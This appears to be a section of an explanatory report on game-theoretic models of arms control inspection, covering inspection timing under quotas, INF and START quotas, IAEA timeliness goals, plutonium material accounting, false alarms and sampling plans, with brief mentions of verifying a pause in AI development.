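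Avenhaus and Krieger describe an inspection schedule used at European stores of spent nuclear fuel. Inspectors may make an interim visit every three months, and they verify the whole inventory at the end of the year. In one model of such stores, the operator knows the three possible dates and the number of interim visits, but not which dates the inspectors have chosen. The year-end check is not random, so everyone would notice if the inspectors skipped it, while a skipped random visit is easier to hide.

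For this problem, von Stengel suggests a public "roulette wheel" that decides, with a probability both sides can verify, whether an inspection takes place. A treaty could then specify an overall frequency of inspections instead of a fixed number. Without a record of the draws, the inspectee would struggle to tell whether the inspector was keeping to its rule. An honest inspector with a rate of 0.2 will make no visits in about 7 per cent of years, and one that has secretly halved its rate will make none in about 28 per cent, so a year without visits would prove little.

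To create a record, a third party could draw the whole year's visits in advance, keep the list sealed and publish it the following January. The inspectee could then check that every visit on the list took place. But the list would be a target for spies, because a government that read it would know in which months it could cheat without being inspected. Publishing the list would also only reveal skipped visits, not prevent them, so there has to be some consequence for skipping.

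Writing a number of visits into the treaty is simpler, and both sides can count them. This binds the inspector only if the treaty requires the visits, because a quota that merely permits three visits a year leaves the inspector free to make none. With a fixed number, the inspectee also knows when the visits have run out, and in von Stengel's version with many periods it complies only until then.

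Another option is to let an agency with its own budget decide whether to inspect. If member governments have already paid for the inspectors, an extra visit costs the agency very little, and it has hardly any reason to skip one. The governments could still be tempted to save money by cutting the next budget. After years of clean reports, a finance ministry could complain as the Munich treasurer did about ticket inspectors. Funding the agency for several years at a time would delay such cuts but not prevent them.

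Finally, the inspector may keep its word to protect its reputation. Suppose the game repeats every month and both sides can see whether the inspector has made every visit that was drawn. If it skips one, the inspectee stops trusting the announcement, and both sides return permanently to the equilibrium without commitment. Skipping a visit gains the inspector 5 now but lowers its payoff by about 6.7 in every later month. The inspector will therefore make the visit if it values a payoff next month at 43 per cent or more of the same payoff now. If the inspectee notices only one skipped visit in ten, this threshold rises to 88 per cent, which is equivalent to valuing a payoff a year away at about 22 per cent of the same payoff today. Many governments would probably meet that standard, although one that expects to lose office within months might not.

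Regular visits let an inspector build a record that the other side can check. Much of arms control monitoring leaves no such record. An inspectee can count the teams that arrive at its borders, but it cannot see how many analysts a rival has assigned to satellite images of its territory, or whether anyone looked at them this month. A promise to keep watching from a distance is therefore harder to believe than a promise to visit.

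## When should a limited number of inspections be made?

The month-long test ban game treats each month separately, so a visit in March has no effect on what the inspector can do in April. But if a treaty sets a quota of three visits a year, each visit leaves fewer for the remaining months, and both sides can count how many are left. Dresher modelled this problem in 1962, and most later work on the timing of inspections builds on his game.

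### Dresher's game

The game lasts n periods, here called months, and the inspector can make up to m visits. Each month, the inspector decides whether to visit and the inspectee simultaneously decides whether to violate. A visit detects a violation if and only if one occurs that month, and detection ends the game. The inspectee sees every visit and intends at most one violation.

In Dresher's model, the inspector gains as much from catching a violation as it loses from missing one. Von Stengel solves a more general version in which the penalty for a caught violation can be any size. For simplicity, we can count the inspectee's gain from an uncaught violation as 1 and its loss from a caught one as b = f/g, which is 80/20, or 4, in the running example. The inspector no longer loses anything by making a visit except the chance to use it later.

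Let w(n, m) be the inspectee's expected payoff when n months and m visits remain. This table shows the inspectee's payoff for each pair of choices in the first of those months.

| | Inspectee complies | Inspectee violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector visits** | w(n−1, m−1) | −b |
| **Inspector does not visit** | w(n−1, m) | 1 |

The left-hand cells contain the values of shorter games of the same kind, so we solve the shortest games first and use their values to solve longer ones. If no visits remain, the inspectee can violate safely and w is 1. If at least as many visits as months remain, the inspector can visit every month and w is 0.

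The general solution uses C(n, i), the number of ways to choose i things from n. Define

s(n, m) = C(n, 0)b^m + C(n, 1)b^(m−1) + … + C(n, m).

The inspector then visits in the first month with probability s(n−1, m−1)/s(n, m), and the inspectee's expected gain is

w(n, m) = C(n−1, m)/s(n, m).

After each month the players apply the same formulas to the months and visits that are left.

### One visit in three months

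A small case shows where these formulas come from. Suppose that two months and one visit remain, and that the inspector visits in the first month with probability p. An inspectee that violates at once expects (1 − p) − 4p, or 1 − 5p. If it waits and the visit takes place in the first month, it can violate in the second without being inspected and gain 1. If the visit does not take place in the first month, it is certain to come in the second, so the inspectee complies and gets 0. The expected gain from waiting is therefore p. The two options are equal when p is 1/6, and the inspectee's expected gain is then 1/6.

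With one more month at the start, violating at once is again worth 1 − 5p. Waiting is worth 1 if the visit takes place now and 1/6 if it doesn't, or p + (1 − p)/6 on average. The two are equal when p is 1/7, which makes the inspectee's average gain 2/7.

The single visit thus falls in the first month with probability 1/7 and in the second with probability 6/7 × 1/6, which is also 1/7. That leaves 5/7 for the third. Von Stengel notes that with one visit in any number of months, every month has the same chance of being visited except the last, whose chance is 1 + b times as large.

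If each month had a 1/3 chance of being inspected, the inspectee could wait for the visit and violate afterwards. This would succeed whenever the visit came in the first or second month, for an expected gain of 2/3. The inspector has to save its visit most of the time, because a visit still to come protects every remaining month. But it can't always wait until the last month, or the inspectee could violate in either of the first two without being caught.

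### Three visits in twelve months

For a year with three visits, s(12, 3) is 64 + 192 + 264 + 220 = 740 and s(11, 2) is 115. The inspector visits in the first month with probability 115/740, or about 0.16. The inspectee's expected gain is 165/740, or about 0.22.

The inspector's payoff depends on whether it can commit to the schedule. In the next table, the inspector loses 1 from an uncaught violation and 0.4 from a caught one, the same ratio as before. "With commitment" refers to inspector leadership.

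| Visits a year | Chance of a visit in the first month | Inspectee's expected gain | Inspector's payoff without commitment | Inspector's payoff with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.69 | −0.95 | −0.69 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.42 | −0.90 | −0.42 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.22 | −0.84 | −0.22 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.10 | −0.79 | −0.10 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.01 | −0.69 | −0.01 |

The chance of an inspection in the first month rises toward 0.2, the deterrence threshold, as the quota grows. It stays below the threshold because an inspectee that complies this month may still be able to violate later without being inspected. The inspector only has to make violating now no better than waiting, so the more valuable waiting is, the less likely an inspection this month needs to be.

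In the fourth column, an inspector that can't commit itself still does surprisingly badly with six visits a year. With three, the two sides' payoffs imply that the inspectee violates in about 93 per cent of years and the inspector catches it in 14 per cent. An unused visit is so valuable that the inspector will use one only if it thinks a violation is fairly likely, so violations have to be common in equilibrium. The 93 per cent figure is not a reliable forecast for any real treaty, since it assumes an inspectee that cares only about these payoffs and an inspector that saves its visits whenever it expects compliance. It seems safer to conclude from the last two columns that a larger quota achieves little unless something also makes the inspector use its visits.

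### An inspectee that violates more than once

A government that wants a bomb may divert nuclear material in many small amounts. Von Stengel's model therefore allows several violations, each with its own reward, and the largest reward may come with the last portion of material. The game continues after an uncaught violation, and the inspectee keeps what it has gained.

The best inspection schedule is the same however many violations the inspectee intends, even though the inspector usually cannot know whether anything happened in a month without a visit. With three visits in twelve months and equal rewards, the inspectee's expected gain rises from 0.22 for one intended violation to 0.39 for two and 0.67 for nine, while the chance of a first-month visit stays at 115/740. Dresher had solved the two extreme cases, a single violation and as many as possible, without working out the inspection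 probabilities. Von Stengel thinks that if Dresher had calculated them, he would have noticed that they were the same in both cases.

The result requires the penalty for each violation to be proportional to the reward at stake, and von Stengel proves that it fails under any other penalty rule. If the penalty for a government's last theft of plutonium is no greater than for its first, even though the last completes a weapon, the best schedule depends on how far the government has got, which the inspector does not know.

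It also matters that the first detection ends the game. In *On the Inspection Game*, Ferguson and Melolidakis study a version that continues after a detection. A company has truckloads of toxic waste and can dump one a day in a river. Dumping costs nothing if no inspector is watching and 1 if one is, while legal disposal costs 1/2. Each load is then a separate decision, and the inspector watches with probability 1/2 every day until its visits run out. An inspector with a single visit for twenty days has an even chance of using it on the first day. Ferguson and Melolidakis point out that this contradicts the usual advice to keep a threat in reserve. They think von Stengel's rule suits arms control better, presumably because a government that has been found cheating can expect much closer attention afterwards.

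### Violations after the last visit

When the inspector announces its schedule and keeps to it, the inspectee complies as long as any visits remain and violates once they run out. Von Stengel proves this for any number of periods and visits, extending a 1966 result of Maschler's. The inspector therefore never catches a violation. With three visits in twelve months, the inspector uses all three before the last month in 22 per cent of years, and the inspectee violates in those years.

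Three visits in twelve months average 0.25 per month, which is above the announced rate of 0.2 that was enough to stop violations altogether in the one-month game. The inspectee gains here only because it can see the visits. If it could not, the inspector could choose three months at random, giving every month a 0.25 chance of a visit, and the inspectee would never gain by violating. Avenhaus and Krieger make the same comparison for two periods and one visit, and also find that an inspectee does better when it can act on what it has seen. Since on-site inspectors can hardly hide their arrival, the inspectee will usually know when the quota has run out.

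### Ways to protect the end of the year

One remedy, which von Stengel mentions but does not work out, is to replace the quota with a public draw. If each month carried a one-in-five chance of a visit, regardless of earlier visits, the inspectee would never have a month in which it could safely commit a violation. The inspector would deter every violation with an average of 2.4 visits a year, fewer than under the quota of three.

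The difficulty is political, because a government that bargained over the difference between three visits and seven might not accept a rule without a maximum. The draw would call for four or more visits in about one year in five, and six or more in about one year in fifty. If the treaty capped the draw at three visits, the inspectee could once again wait for the third and then violate the treaty.

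Carrying unused visits forward is a milder change. We can use the same recursion to calculate how much it would help over two years, assuming the inspectee intends one violation and the inspector announces its rule. In the third row, the inspector can also use the second year's visits in the first year.

| Arrangement over two years | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|
| Three visits each year, unused visits lapse | 0.34 |
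| Three visits each year, unused visits carry forward | 0.25 |
| Six visits at any time in the two years | 0.14 |
| Monthly draw with a chance of 0.2 and no cap | 0 |

Carry-over helps because an inspector with a visit left in December can save it for the next year. Borrowing adds about the same benefit again. The longer the period over which the inspector can pool its visits, the closer the result comes to that of the monthly draw, provided that the quota averages more than one visit every five months. Two visits a year average only one every six months, so an inspectee that picked its month at random would face a one-in-six chance of a visit and gain 1/6 on average, however long the pooling period.

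A third idea is to make the length of the game uncertain. Von Stengel proposes replacing the fixed number of periods with a random number of suspicious events, which fits a test ban because nobody knows in advance how many earthquakes a year will bring. But an inspectee that has seen the last visit still knows that the next event won't be inspected. Uncertainty would deter it only if the quota could be renewed on a date it didn't know, with at least a one-in-five chance of a visit in every month after the old quota ran out, which would be equivalent to the monthly draw.

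### Annual quotas in the INF and START treaties

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, chose fixed quotas. The treaty texts set these yearly limits for each side.

| Treaty | Short-notice inspections allowed each year |
|---|---|
| INF (1987) | 20 for three years, then 15 for five years, then 10 for five years |
| START (1991) | 15 to check declared data, and 10 to count warheads on missiles |
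| New START (2010) | 18, of which 10 at bases with deployed weapons and 8 at other sites |

These quotas are all far larger than the three visits that Khrushchev offered for a test ban. In a game with one site and twelve months, even ten visits would leave the inspectee almost nothing to gain. But inspectors had to spread the visits their quotas allowed over dozens of places, so the chance of a visit to any one base in a given month was small. If a treaty also limits the visits to each base, the end-game can arise at a single base while plenty of the national quota remains.

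The INF quota fell over time, which makes sense because the two sides had to destroy their missiles in the treaty's first three years and there was less to inspect afterwards. Under the START treaties the two sides kept large forces, so the need for inspections did not decline in the same way.

There are two reasons to doubt that either side saw the end of an inspection year as an opportunity. First, the quota inspections were never the only check. Satellites continued to pass overhead after the last visit, and inspectors watched the gates of certain missile factories all year. Second, a missile built and hidden in November can still be found in January, when a new quota begins. In Dresher's game a violation can no longer be detected once its month is over, but a real government has to keep the missile hidden from every later inspection, and its gain depends on how long it can do so.

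There is also little sign that such models have shaped these treaties. Avenhaus and Krieger say that analysts have used inspection-timing games much less for other agreements than for the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### When the gain depends on the time to detection

If a violation leaves lasting evidence, the inspector wants to find it soon. Avenhaus describes a model of one site over one year, with a final inspection that is certain to find any violation. Before then, the inspector makes one interim visit, which finds an existing violation with probability d. Both the inspectee's gain and the inspector's loss grow in proportion to how long the violation goes undetected. *Playing for time* (2005), by Avenhaus and Canty, gives the full analysis, including false alarms, which are left out here.

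Suppose first that the interim visit always detects a violation that has already begun. A violation that starts on 1 January goes undetected until the visit, and one that starts just after the visit until the end of the year. The inspector makes both periods equal, at six months, by visiting at the end of June.

If the visit detects an ongoing violation only with probability d, the best date is earlier, after 12d/(1 + d) months, and the expected time to detection is 12/(1 + d) months. If d is 0.5, the inspector should visit after four months. A violation that starts in January then has an even chance of lasting four months or twelve, an average of eight, and one that starts just after the visit lasts eight months.

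Avenhaus and Krieger extend this to any number of interim visits. With k visits, the expected time is 12/(1 + kd) months. Three visits that never miss a violation should be three months apart, which limits a violation to three months. If each visit has only an even chance of detecting a violation, the visits should come after 2.4, 4.8 and 7.2 months, and the expected time rises to 4.8 months.

These dates are fixed, and the inspector can announce them. Announcing them does no harm here, though it was disastrous in the month-long test ban game, because a violation committed before the visit is still there for the inspectors to find, and an inspectee that sees the visit can always act just after it whether or not it knew the date. Fixed, announced dates are also convenient for an inspectorate, because hosts have time to arrange access and inspectors don't have to follow a random draw that,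 in an example from Avenhaus and Krieger, sends them to a plant at 2:17 on a Sunday morning.

Random timing helps again if the inspectee can't see the visit or must choose the date of its violation in advance. In the mathematician H. Diamond's 1982 model, the inspector picks a date at random from roughly the first seven and a half months of the year. If the inspection never misses a violation, the expected time to detection falls from 6 months to about 4.4. *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* (Rothenstein and Zamir, 2002) extends the model to inspections that can give wrong results. Avenhaus concludes that a small change in what the inspectee knows can change the best timetable from fixed to random, and that even a specialist can hardly guess the answer to a new problem from the answers to old ones.

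Whether such a schedule deters depends on the penalty, measured here in months of undetected violation, so that a penalty of nine months cancels the gain from nine months of violation. With one visible visit that is certain to detect any violation under way, any penalty above six months is enough and leaves the inspector some choice of date. If the penalty is nine months, a visit at any time from the end of March to the end of September will deter. If the visit misses a violation half the time (d = 0.5), the range shrinks to the end of March to the end of June. Avenhaus calls this range the cone of deterrence, a name he takes from the game theorist Marc Kilgour. Whenever the range exists, it includes the date that minimizes the time to detection, so an inspector that is unsure of the penalty can use that date.

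### How soon is soon enough?

A model in which the inspectee's gain rises steadily suits an illegal factory that produces a little more every month, but not a bomb, which a government either finishes before anyone intervenes or does not. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus, 2001) therefore uses a critical time, the longest time that may pass before detection if the agreement is to achieve its purpose. *A sequential attribute sampling inspection game for item facilities*, by the same researchers and also from 2001, applies the idea to stores of many identical items. A pause in AI development would need a comparable figure, the response window, which is the time between the start of a breakout and the point after which a response would come too late.

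Avenhaus and Krieger connect both kinds of model to the wording of the IAEA's safeguards. The 1972 document calls for "timely detection" of a diversion and for deterrence through "early detection". Early detection is a matter of degree, as in the model with a steadily growing gain, while timely detection either happens or does not.

They also treat Dresher's game as a critical-time model. Each period lasts as long as the critical time, and a violation succeeds if it goes undetected in its own period, even if a later inspection would reveal it. In the formulas for w(n, m), the value of a quota then depends sharply on the critical time. In this table, the penalty is still four times the gain, and up to three visible visits are allowed each year.

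| Critical time | Periods in a year | Inspectee's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 52 | 0.74 |
| One month | 12 | 0.22 |
| Three months | 4 | 0.006 |

The critical time for nuclear material depends on how much work it takes to make a bomb from it. According to Avenhaus and Krieger, the IAEA's 2002 figures for conversion time, the time needed to turn the material into the metal components of a weapon, ranged from seven days for plutonium metal to a year for low-enriched uranium.

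The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets timeliness goals, the periods within which it aims to detect a diversion of nuclear material, based on how long a state would need to convert the material into weapon components. The 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary gives one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium that have not been in a reactor, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and one year for material that needs further enrichment or irradiation, such as low-enriched uranium. The agency may use longer periods for a state in which it has found no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

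The three-month goal matches the quarterly visits to European stores of spent fuel. The one-month goal is much more demanding. With twelve periods in a year and the same penalty, the inspector would need six visits to bring the inspectee's expected gain below 1 per cent, and monthly visits to eliminate it.

For plutonium metal, even that might not be enough. If conversion takes seven days, inspectors could meet the agency's one-month detection goal and still arrive three weeks after the stolen metal had become part of a weapon. A critical time of one week would require 52 visits a year, and it would probably be easier to keep cameras, seals or resident inspectors at the site.

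## How much must inspectors sample, and what do false alarms do?

Once inspectors have a timetable, they still need to know how much to examine and what to conclude from the results. In a plant that handles plutonium, the measurements are slightly wrong even when the operator is honest, so inspectors have to decide how large a discrepancy justifies an accusation.

A statistician would treat an inspection as a hypothesis test. The inspector assumes that the inspectee is complying and rejects this only if the evidence would be very unlikely under that assumption. The inspectee, as Avenhaus and colleagues stress, can manipulate the data to hide what it has done, whereas nobody arranges a drug trial's results to mislead the researcher. The best test therefore depends on how a clever violator would arrange the evidence.

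### Two kinds of error

The false-alarm probability, α, is the chance that the inspector raises an alarm against a party that complied. The missed-detection probability, β, is the chance that the inspector fails to raise one against a party that violated the treaty, so the detection probability d is 1 − β. An inspector that demands less evidence before raising an alarm will miss fewer violations but accuse more innocent parties. Better measurements or more data can reduce both errors.

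For this reason O'Neill objects to rating a verification system by its detection probability alone. In 1979 the US Secretary of Defense, Harold Brown, described a scale on which American intelligence agencies had "high confidence" in a system that would detect at least 90 per cent of violations. Any system could reach the top of that scale if officials declared a violation on the slightest evidence. O'Neill instead plots a curve of detection probability against false-alarm probability. One system is better than another if its curve is higher throughout, and a government's fears and expectations determine only which point on the curve it chooses.

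### Accounting for plutonium

Material accounting relies on the fact that matter doesn't vanish. For any period, inspectors calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If a plant starts the month with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 60 kg and ships 50 kg, it should finish with 110 kg. If inspectors then measure 103 kg, 7 kg is unaccounted for. Even when no plutonium has been diverted or lost, measurement errors push this figure above zero in some months and below zero in others.

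Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, assume that these errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the inspectee diverts M kg, the detection probability is

d = Φ(M/σ − z),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the alarm threshold in standard deviations. The choice of α fixes z, which is about 1.64 for a false-alarm probability of 5 per cent.

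The IAEA sets M to the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear device. For plutonium this is about 8 kg, according to Avenhaus and Krieger. The next table shows the chance of detecting a diversion of 8 kg.

| False-alarm probability | σ = 2 kg | σ = 4 kg | σ = 8 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 82% | 14% | 2% |
| 1% | 95% | 37% | 9% |
| 5% | 99% | 64% | 26% |
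| 20% | 99.9% | 88% | 56% |

An inspector can have a high detection rate and few false alarms if the measurement error is a quarter of the significant quantity, but no threshold achieves both if the error is as large as the significant quantity. Large plants are harder to inspect because an error of 1 per cent on 800 kg is 8 kg.

### Spreading a diversion over several months

An inspectee that wants 8 kg can take it in stages. Suppose the error in a plant's monthly material balance has a standard deviation of 4 kg. The errors in the opening stock, the flow and the closing stock contribute variances of 6, 4 and 6 kg². January's closing stock is also February's opening stock, so if inspectors overestimate it, January's balance understates the missing material and February's overstates it by the same amount.

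Over these two months, the inspectors could test each balance separately, with a false-alarm probability of 2.5 per cent for each. They would then have a 54 per cent chance of detecting a diversion if the inspectee took all 8 kg in one month, but only a 33 per cent chance if it took 4 kg in each. They do better by adding the two balances and testing the total. The error in the shared stocktaking cancels out, and the detection probability is 56 per cent however the inspectee divides the 8 kg. The overall false-alarm probability is 5 per cent with either method.

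An inspector who knew that the inspectee would take everything in January could design a test for that plan with a 70 per cent chance of detecting it. But if the inspectee takes 4 kg each month, the two monthly figures add no useful information to their total, and no test with the same false-alarm probability has more than a 56 per cent chance of detection. Neither side can therefore do better against the other. Avenhaus and Zamir cite an earlier proof by Avenhaus that this holds for any number of periods with normally distributed errors. The proof gives a theoretical basis for the test of the total, which safeguards analysts already used.

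The proof also shows that an inspectee spreading the diversion over twelve such months should take 1.3 kg in each of the first and last months and 0.5 kg in each of the ten between. The first and last months are slightly safer because one of the stocktaking errors in each appears in only one balance, so no neighbouring month helps to correct it. The errors in twelve months of flow accumulate, and the chance of detection falls to 27 per cent. When Avenhaus and Zamir let both sides act month by month, they also find cases in which the inspectee takes everything in one period, because the inspectors measure that period much less precisely than the other.

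Strangely, the best test ignores all the stocktakings between the first and the last. That makes sense only if the timing of detection does not matter, and for plutonium it matters a great deal. Avenhaus and Zamir therefore analyze a second game with two periods, in which early detection is valuable and the inspectee can abandon a diversion it has begun. The more material is missing after the first period, the less evidence the inspector should require in the second. The inspectee should complete its diversion only if the first balance does not look too suspicious. Avenhaus and Zamir calculated numerical examples because the equations were too complicated to solve in general.

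### Who should set the false-alarm rate?

The statistical test and the diversion plan in the two-month example do not depend on how much either government fears an accusation. Avenhaus and Zamir use this to divide the inspection game into two simpler ones. The first, a technical game, is zero-sum. For a fixed false-alarm probability, the inspector tries to miss as few violations as possible, while the inspectee tries to make it miss as many as possible. The solution gives both the best test and the best diversion plan. The second game is nonzero-sum and determines the false-alarm probability and how often the inspectee violates. Political payoffs matter only in this second game. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir's 2002 survey treats material accounting in the same general framework.

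The division is valid under these conditions:

- The inspectee decides at the start whether to violate and how, and can't change its plan later. It diverts either the full critical amount or nothing.
- The inspector raises an alarm only after seeing all the data.
- The payoffs depend on whether there was a violation and whether there was an alarm, but not on the date or the diversion plan.
- A missed violation is the worst outcome for the inspector and the best for the inspectee, which also loses more from a justified alarm than from a false one.
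- As the false-alarm probability rises from 0 to 1, the missed-detection probability falls smoothly from 1 to 0, with diminishing returns.

There is then only one equilibrium value of α, the one that makes the inspectee indifferent between complying and violating. If a false alarm costs a compliant inspectee h, this is the value at which

d = (g + hα)/(g + f).

Without the hα term, this is the deterrence threshold from the test ban game. The term makes deterrence slightly harder, because a government that may be falsely accused has less to gain by complying.

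As an example, we can use the payoffs from the test ban game. The inspectee gains 20 from an undetected violation and loses 80 from a detected one. The inspector loses 100 if a violation goes undetected and 40 if it is detected. We also assume that a false alarm makes the inspectee lose 10 and the inspector lose 20, and that the inspector checks the accounts in every period.

| Quality of the accounts | False-alarm probability | Detection probability | Violation rate |
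|---|---|---|---|
| Worthless | 22% | 22% | 25% |
| σ = 8 kg | 3.4% | 20% | 8.1% |
| σ = 8 kg, penalty doubled to 160 | 1.3% | 11% | 5.6% |
| σ = 4 kg | 0.2% | 20% | 0.8% |

Better measurements lead to fewer false alarms and fewer violations. They hardly change the detection probability, because the inspectee's payoffs determine how much detection is enough.

Doubling the penalty also reduces violations here, which it did not do when the inspector could only choose whether to visit. With a heavier penalty, the inspector can wait for stronger evidence before raising an alarm. It prefers to wait only if violations are rare, so the equilibrium violation rate falls. Tsebelis's claim that penalties have no effect on crime therefore depends partly on how simple the inspector's choice is and on whether the inspector can vary its effort.

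Researchers in medicine and biology often fix the false-alarm probability by convention. Avenhaus and Krieger argue that safeguards inspectors can't do this, because a false accusation has serious consequences for both sides. For a single state, an agency can choose an overall detection probability instead of specifying the payoffs, since both approaches lead to the same inspection effort. This doesn't work for several states with different incentives to cheat. Avenhaus and Krieger recall that some IAEA administrators tried it anyway, and that the statistician Carl Bennett said they wanted "a technical solution of a political problem".

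### Why an alarm is often false

How far a government should believe an alarm depends on how common violations are. If v is the violation rate, Bayes' rule gives the share of alarms that are justified as

vd/(vd + (1 − v)α).

Suppose an inspector checks the accounts of 1,000 plants, ten of which have each diverted 8 kg. Each plant's accounts have an error of 4 kg, and the inspector's alarm threshold gives a false-alarm probability of 5 per cent. The inspector will raise about six justified alarms and about 50 false ones, so 11 per cent of the alarms are justified. A stricter threshold with a false-alarm probability of 0.1 per cent raises that share to 58 per cent, but the inspector then misses 86 per cent of the diversions.

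A second check is usually the better response to an alarm. If it also raises an alarm, the chance of a diversion rises from 11 to 62 per cent. This assumes that the errors in the two checks are independent, which they would not be if a faulty scale had caused both.

Two analysts can also reasonably read the same evidence differently. After the first alarm, one who had put the chance of cheating at 1 per cent should raise it to 11 per cent, while one who had put it at 30 per cent should raise it to 85 per cent. O'Neill thinks differences like this may have contributed to an American dispute in 1987. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of twelve violations or likely violations of arms treaties, and the Arms Control Association, a pressure group, published a reply. O'Neill counts six of the twelve as disputes purely about facts and only two as disputes purely about what the treaties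 meant.

O'Neill gives a numerical example of how a better verification system can leave more doubt after a suspicious reading. One government gets a suspicious or clean reading from an indicator and decides whether to accuse the other of cheating. It does not know how strongly the other government is tempted to cheat. The other government cheats only if its temptation exceeds a threshold that depends on the indicator's quality.

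| | Original system | Improved system |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a suspicious reading after a violation | 30% | 76% |
| Chance of a suspicious reading after compliance | 20% | 10% |
| Violation rate | 53% | 12% |
| Chance of a violation, given a suspicious reading | 63% | 50% |
| Chance of a violation, given a clean reading | 50% | 3% |

The improved system detects cheating more reliably and raises fewer false alarms, and it deters most cheating. Because cheating is now rare, there is an even chance that the other side cheated when the observer gets a suspicious reading. The observer is also unsure what to do, since accusing and staying silent are equally good.

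The improved system does, however, leave the observer in the greatest possible doubt much less often. With the original system, the observer faced even odds after every clean reading, and 75 per cent of readings were clean. With the improved system, it faces even odds only after a suspicious reading, which occurs 18 per cent of the time. Better measurements also do not always make an alarm less convincing. In the plutonium example with the original penalty, reducing the error from 8 kg to 4 kg raises the share of justified alarms from 35 to 43 per cent.

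O'Neill also gives an example in which a better system leads to slightly more cheating. The improvement mainly reduces false alarms, so the observer becomes more cautious about accusing, and the violation rate rises from 12.5 to 14.3 per cent. Both governments still prefer the improved system because the observer's false-alarm probability at its threshold for accusing falls from 24 to 10 per cent.

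Under inspector leadership, the inspector announces its alarm threshold in advance. If the inspectee responds by always complying, every alarm is false, but the inspector must still act on alarms or the threshold will stop deterring violations. O'Neill doubts that a sensible government would follow through on an accusation it did not believe, and so leaves this kind of commitment out of the model. An inspector would find it easier to keep to an announced rule of reinspecting after an alarm than to one of imposing a penalty.

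### How many items to check

Some inspections produce almost no false alarms. A seal on a cask is either intact or broken, and a careful inspector will rarely mistake one for the other. But inspectors may not have time to check every seal, so they check a sample. This is attribute sampling, in which each item either passes or fails.

If the inspectee has falsified D of N items and the inspector checks n of them at random, the inspector overlooks any one falsified item with probability 1 − n/N. The chance of overlooking all D is approximately (1 − n/N)^D. Setting this equal to B, the chance of a miss that the inspector is prepared to accept, gives

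n = N(1 − B^(1/D)).

If ten of 1,000 items are falsified and the inspector accepts a 5 per cent chance of missing all ten, B^(1/D) is 0.05^0.1, or about 0.741. The inspector must then check 1,000 × 0.259, or about 259 items. The exact formula in Avenhaus and Krieger, which assumes the inspector never checks the same item twice, gives 258.

The next table applies the approximate formula to 1,000 items and rounds the results up. The last column is for an inspector that only wants to reach the deterrence threshold of 0.2 from the test ban example.

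| Falsified items (D) | Sample for a 95% chance of detection | Sample for a 20% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 | 200 |
| 2 | 777 | 106 |
| 10 | 259 | 23 |
| 100 | 30 | 3 |

Sampling works well against violations that require many falsified items, but badly against those that require only one. For a given share of false items, the total number of items has little effect on the sample needed. If 100 of 10,000 items are false, the inspector needs 296 checks, not many more than for ten in 1,000. But if the inspectee needs only ten false items among the 10,000, the inspector needs 2,589 checks. The same formula applies to fuel rods and to records of jobs run in a data centre.

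The treaty's purpose determines D. Nuclear inspectors use sampling plans meant to detect the diversion of one significant quantity from a group of similar items, as *An innovative training course on sampling plans using virtual reality* explains. If each item holds 0.8 kg of plutonium, an inspectee that wants 8 kg can empty ten of them or take a tenth of the material from each of 100. The second approach leaves more false items to find, but each is harder to recognize. With 259 checks, the inspector still has a 95 per cent chance of detection if its instrument detects a 10 per cent shortfall at least 11 per cent of the time. If the instrument is worse than that, the inspectee does better by taking a little from many items. Inspectors therefore can't calculate a sample size without knowing what their instruments can detect.

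The European stores of spent fuel each hold between 80 and 190 casks, with 19 fuel elements in each cask. Avenhaus and Krieger assume that each element contains about one significant quantity of plutonium, so the inspectee needs to break only one seal. D is therefore 1, and the sample is N(1 − B). They compare three plans for a store of 100 casks and an expected time to detection of six months. In all three, the inspectee chooses when to act without first seeing the inspectors' visits.

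| Interim visits a year | Seals to check at each visit | Seals a year | Checking time at each visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 84 | 7 hours |
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 4 hours 10 minutes |
| 3 | 46 | 138 | 3 hours 50 minutes |

A single visit requires the fewest checks and the least travel. But a one-day visit leaves only two or three hours for checking seals, so none of the plans fits comfortably into a day. Avenhaus and Krieger say that in practice the IAEA does not trade the number of visits against sample size, because its member states agree on the frequency of visits and the procedures and then budget for them.

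### Computing a safeguards plan

An analyst can work out the plan for a store of identical casks by hand, but a country with several kinds of plant gives both sides far more options. Ward's *A Game Theoretic Approach to Safeguards Selection and Optimization* describes a program from about 2012 for a state with a uranium enrichment plant and a reprocessing plant. The user sets a budget, and the program removes every inspection strategy that costs more. A simulation then calculates the chance of detection for each remaining pair of inspection and diversion strategies, and weights it by the quantity of material and its attractiveness to a bomb maker.

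The program then solves the zero-sum game by fictitious play, a method in which each side repeatedly chooses its best reply to the other's past choices. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average choices approach an equilibrium. An agency could use such a program to find the most it should pay for a new instrument. But the costs in Ward's version are invented, and the program leaves out the legal limits on what the IAEA may do. The payoff also has no term for false alarms. Avenhaus and Zamir showed that the zero-sum form is justified for a fixed false-alarm probability, so a comparison between two instruments could be misleading if one raised many more false alarms than the other.

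A program of this kind needs an exact payoff for every outcome, which analysts can seldom justify. In *Confidence analysis for nuclear arms control*, Beaumont, Evans and colleagues allow some payoffs to lie anywhere within a range. Their program solves the game at points across the range, fits formulas to the results, and passes the formulas to a constraint solver, which is software that looks for values satisfying a set of conditions. An analyst can then check which strategies are never worth using, wherever in the range the true payoff lies. In their example, two parties bargain over the length of a treaty and the number of inspections, and a single pair of payoffs can produce up to ten equilibria.

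The method addresses a weakness of inspection games, but the example is far from a usable plan. Beaumont and colleagues chose the ranges to produce interesting results, and say these ranges do not represent a real case. They also calculate the value of inspections from a version of Dresher's game in which the inspected state breaks the rules at random, regardless of the inspection schedule.

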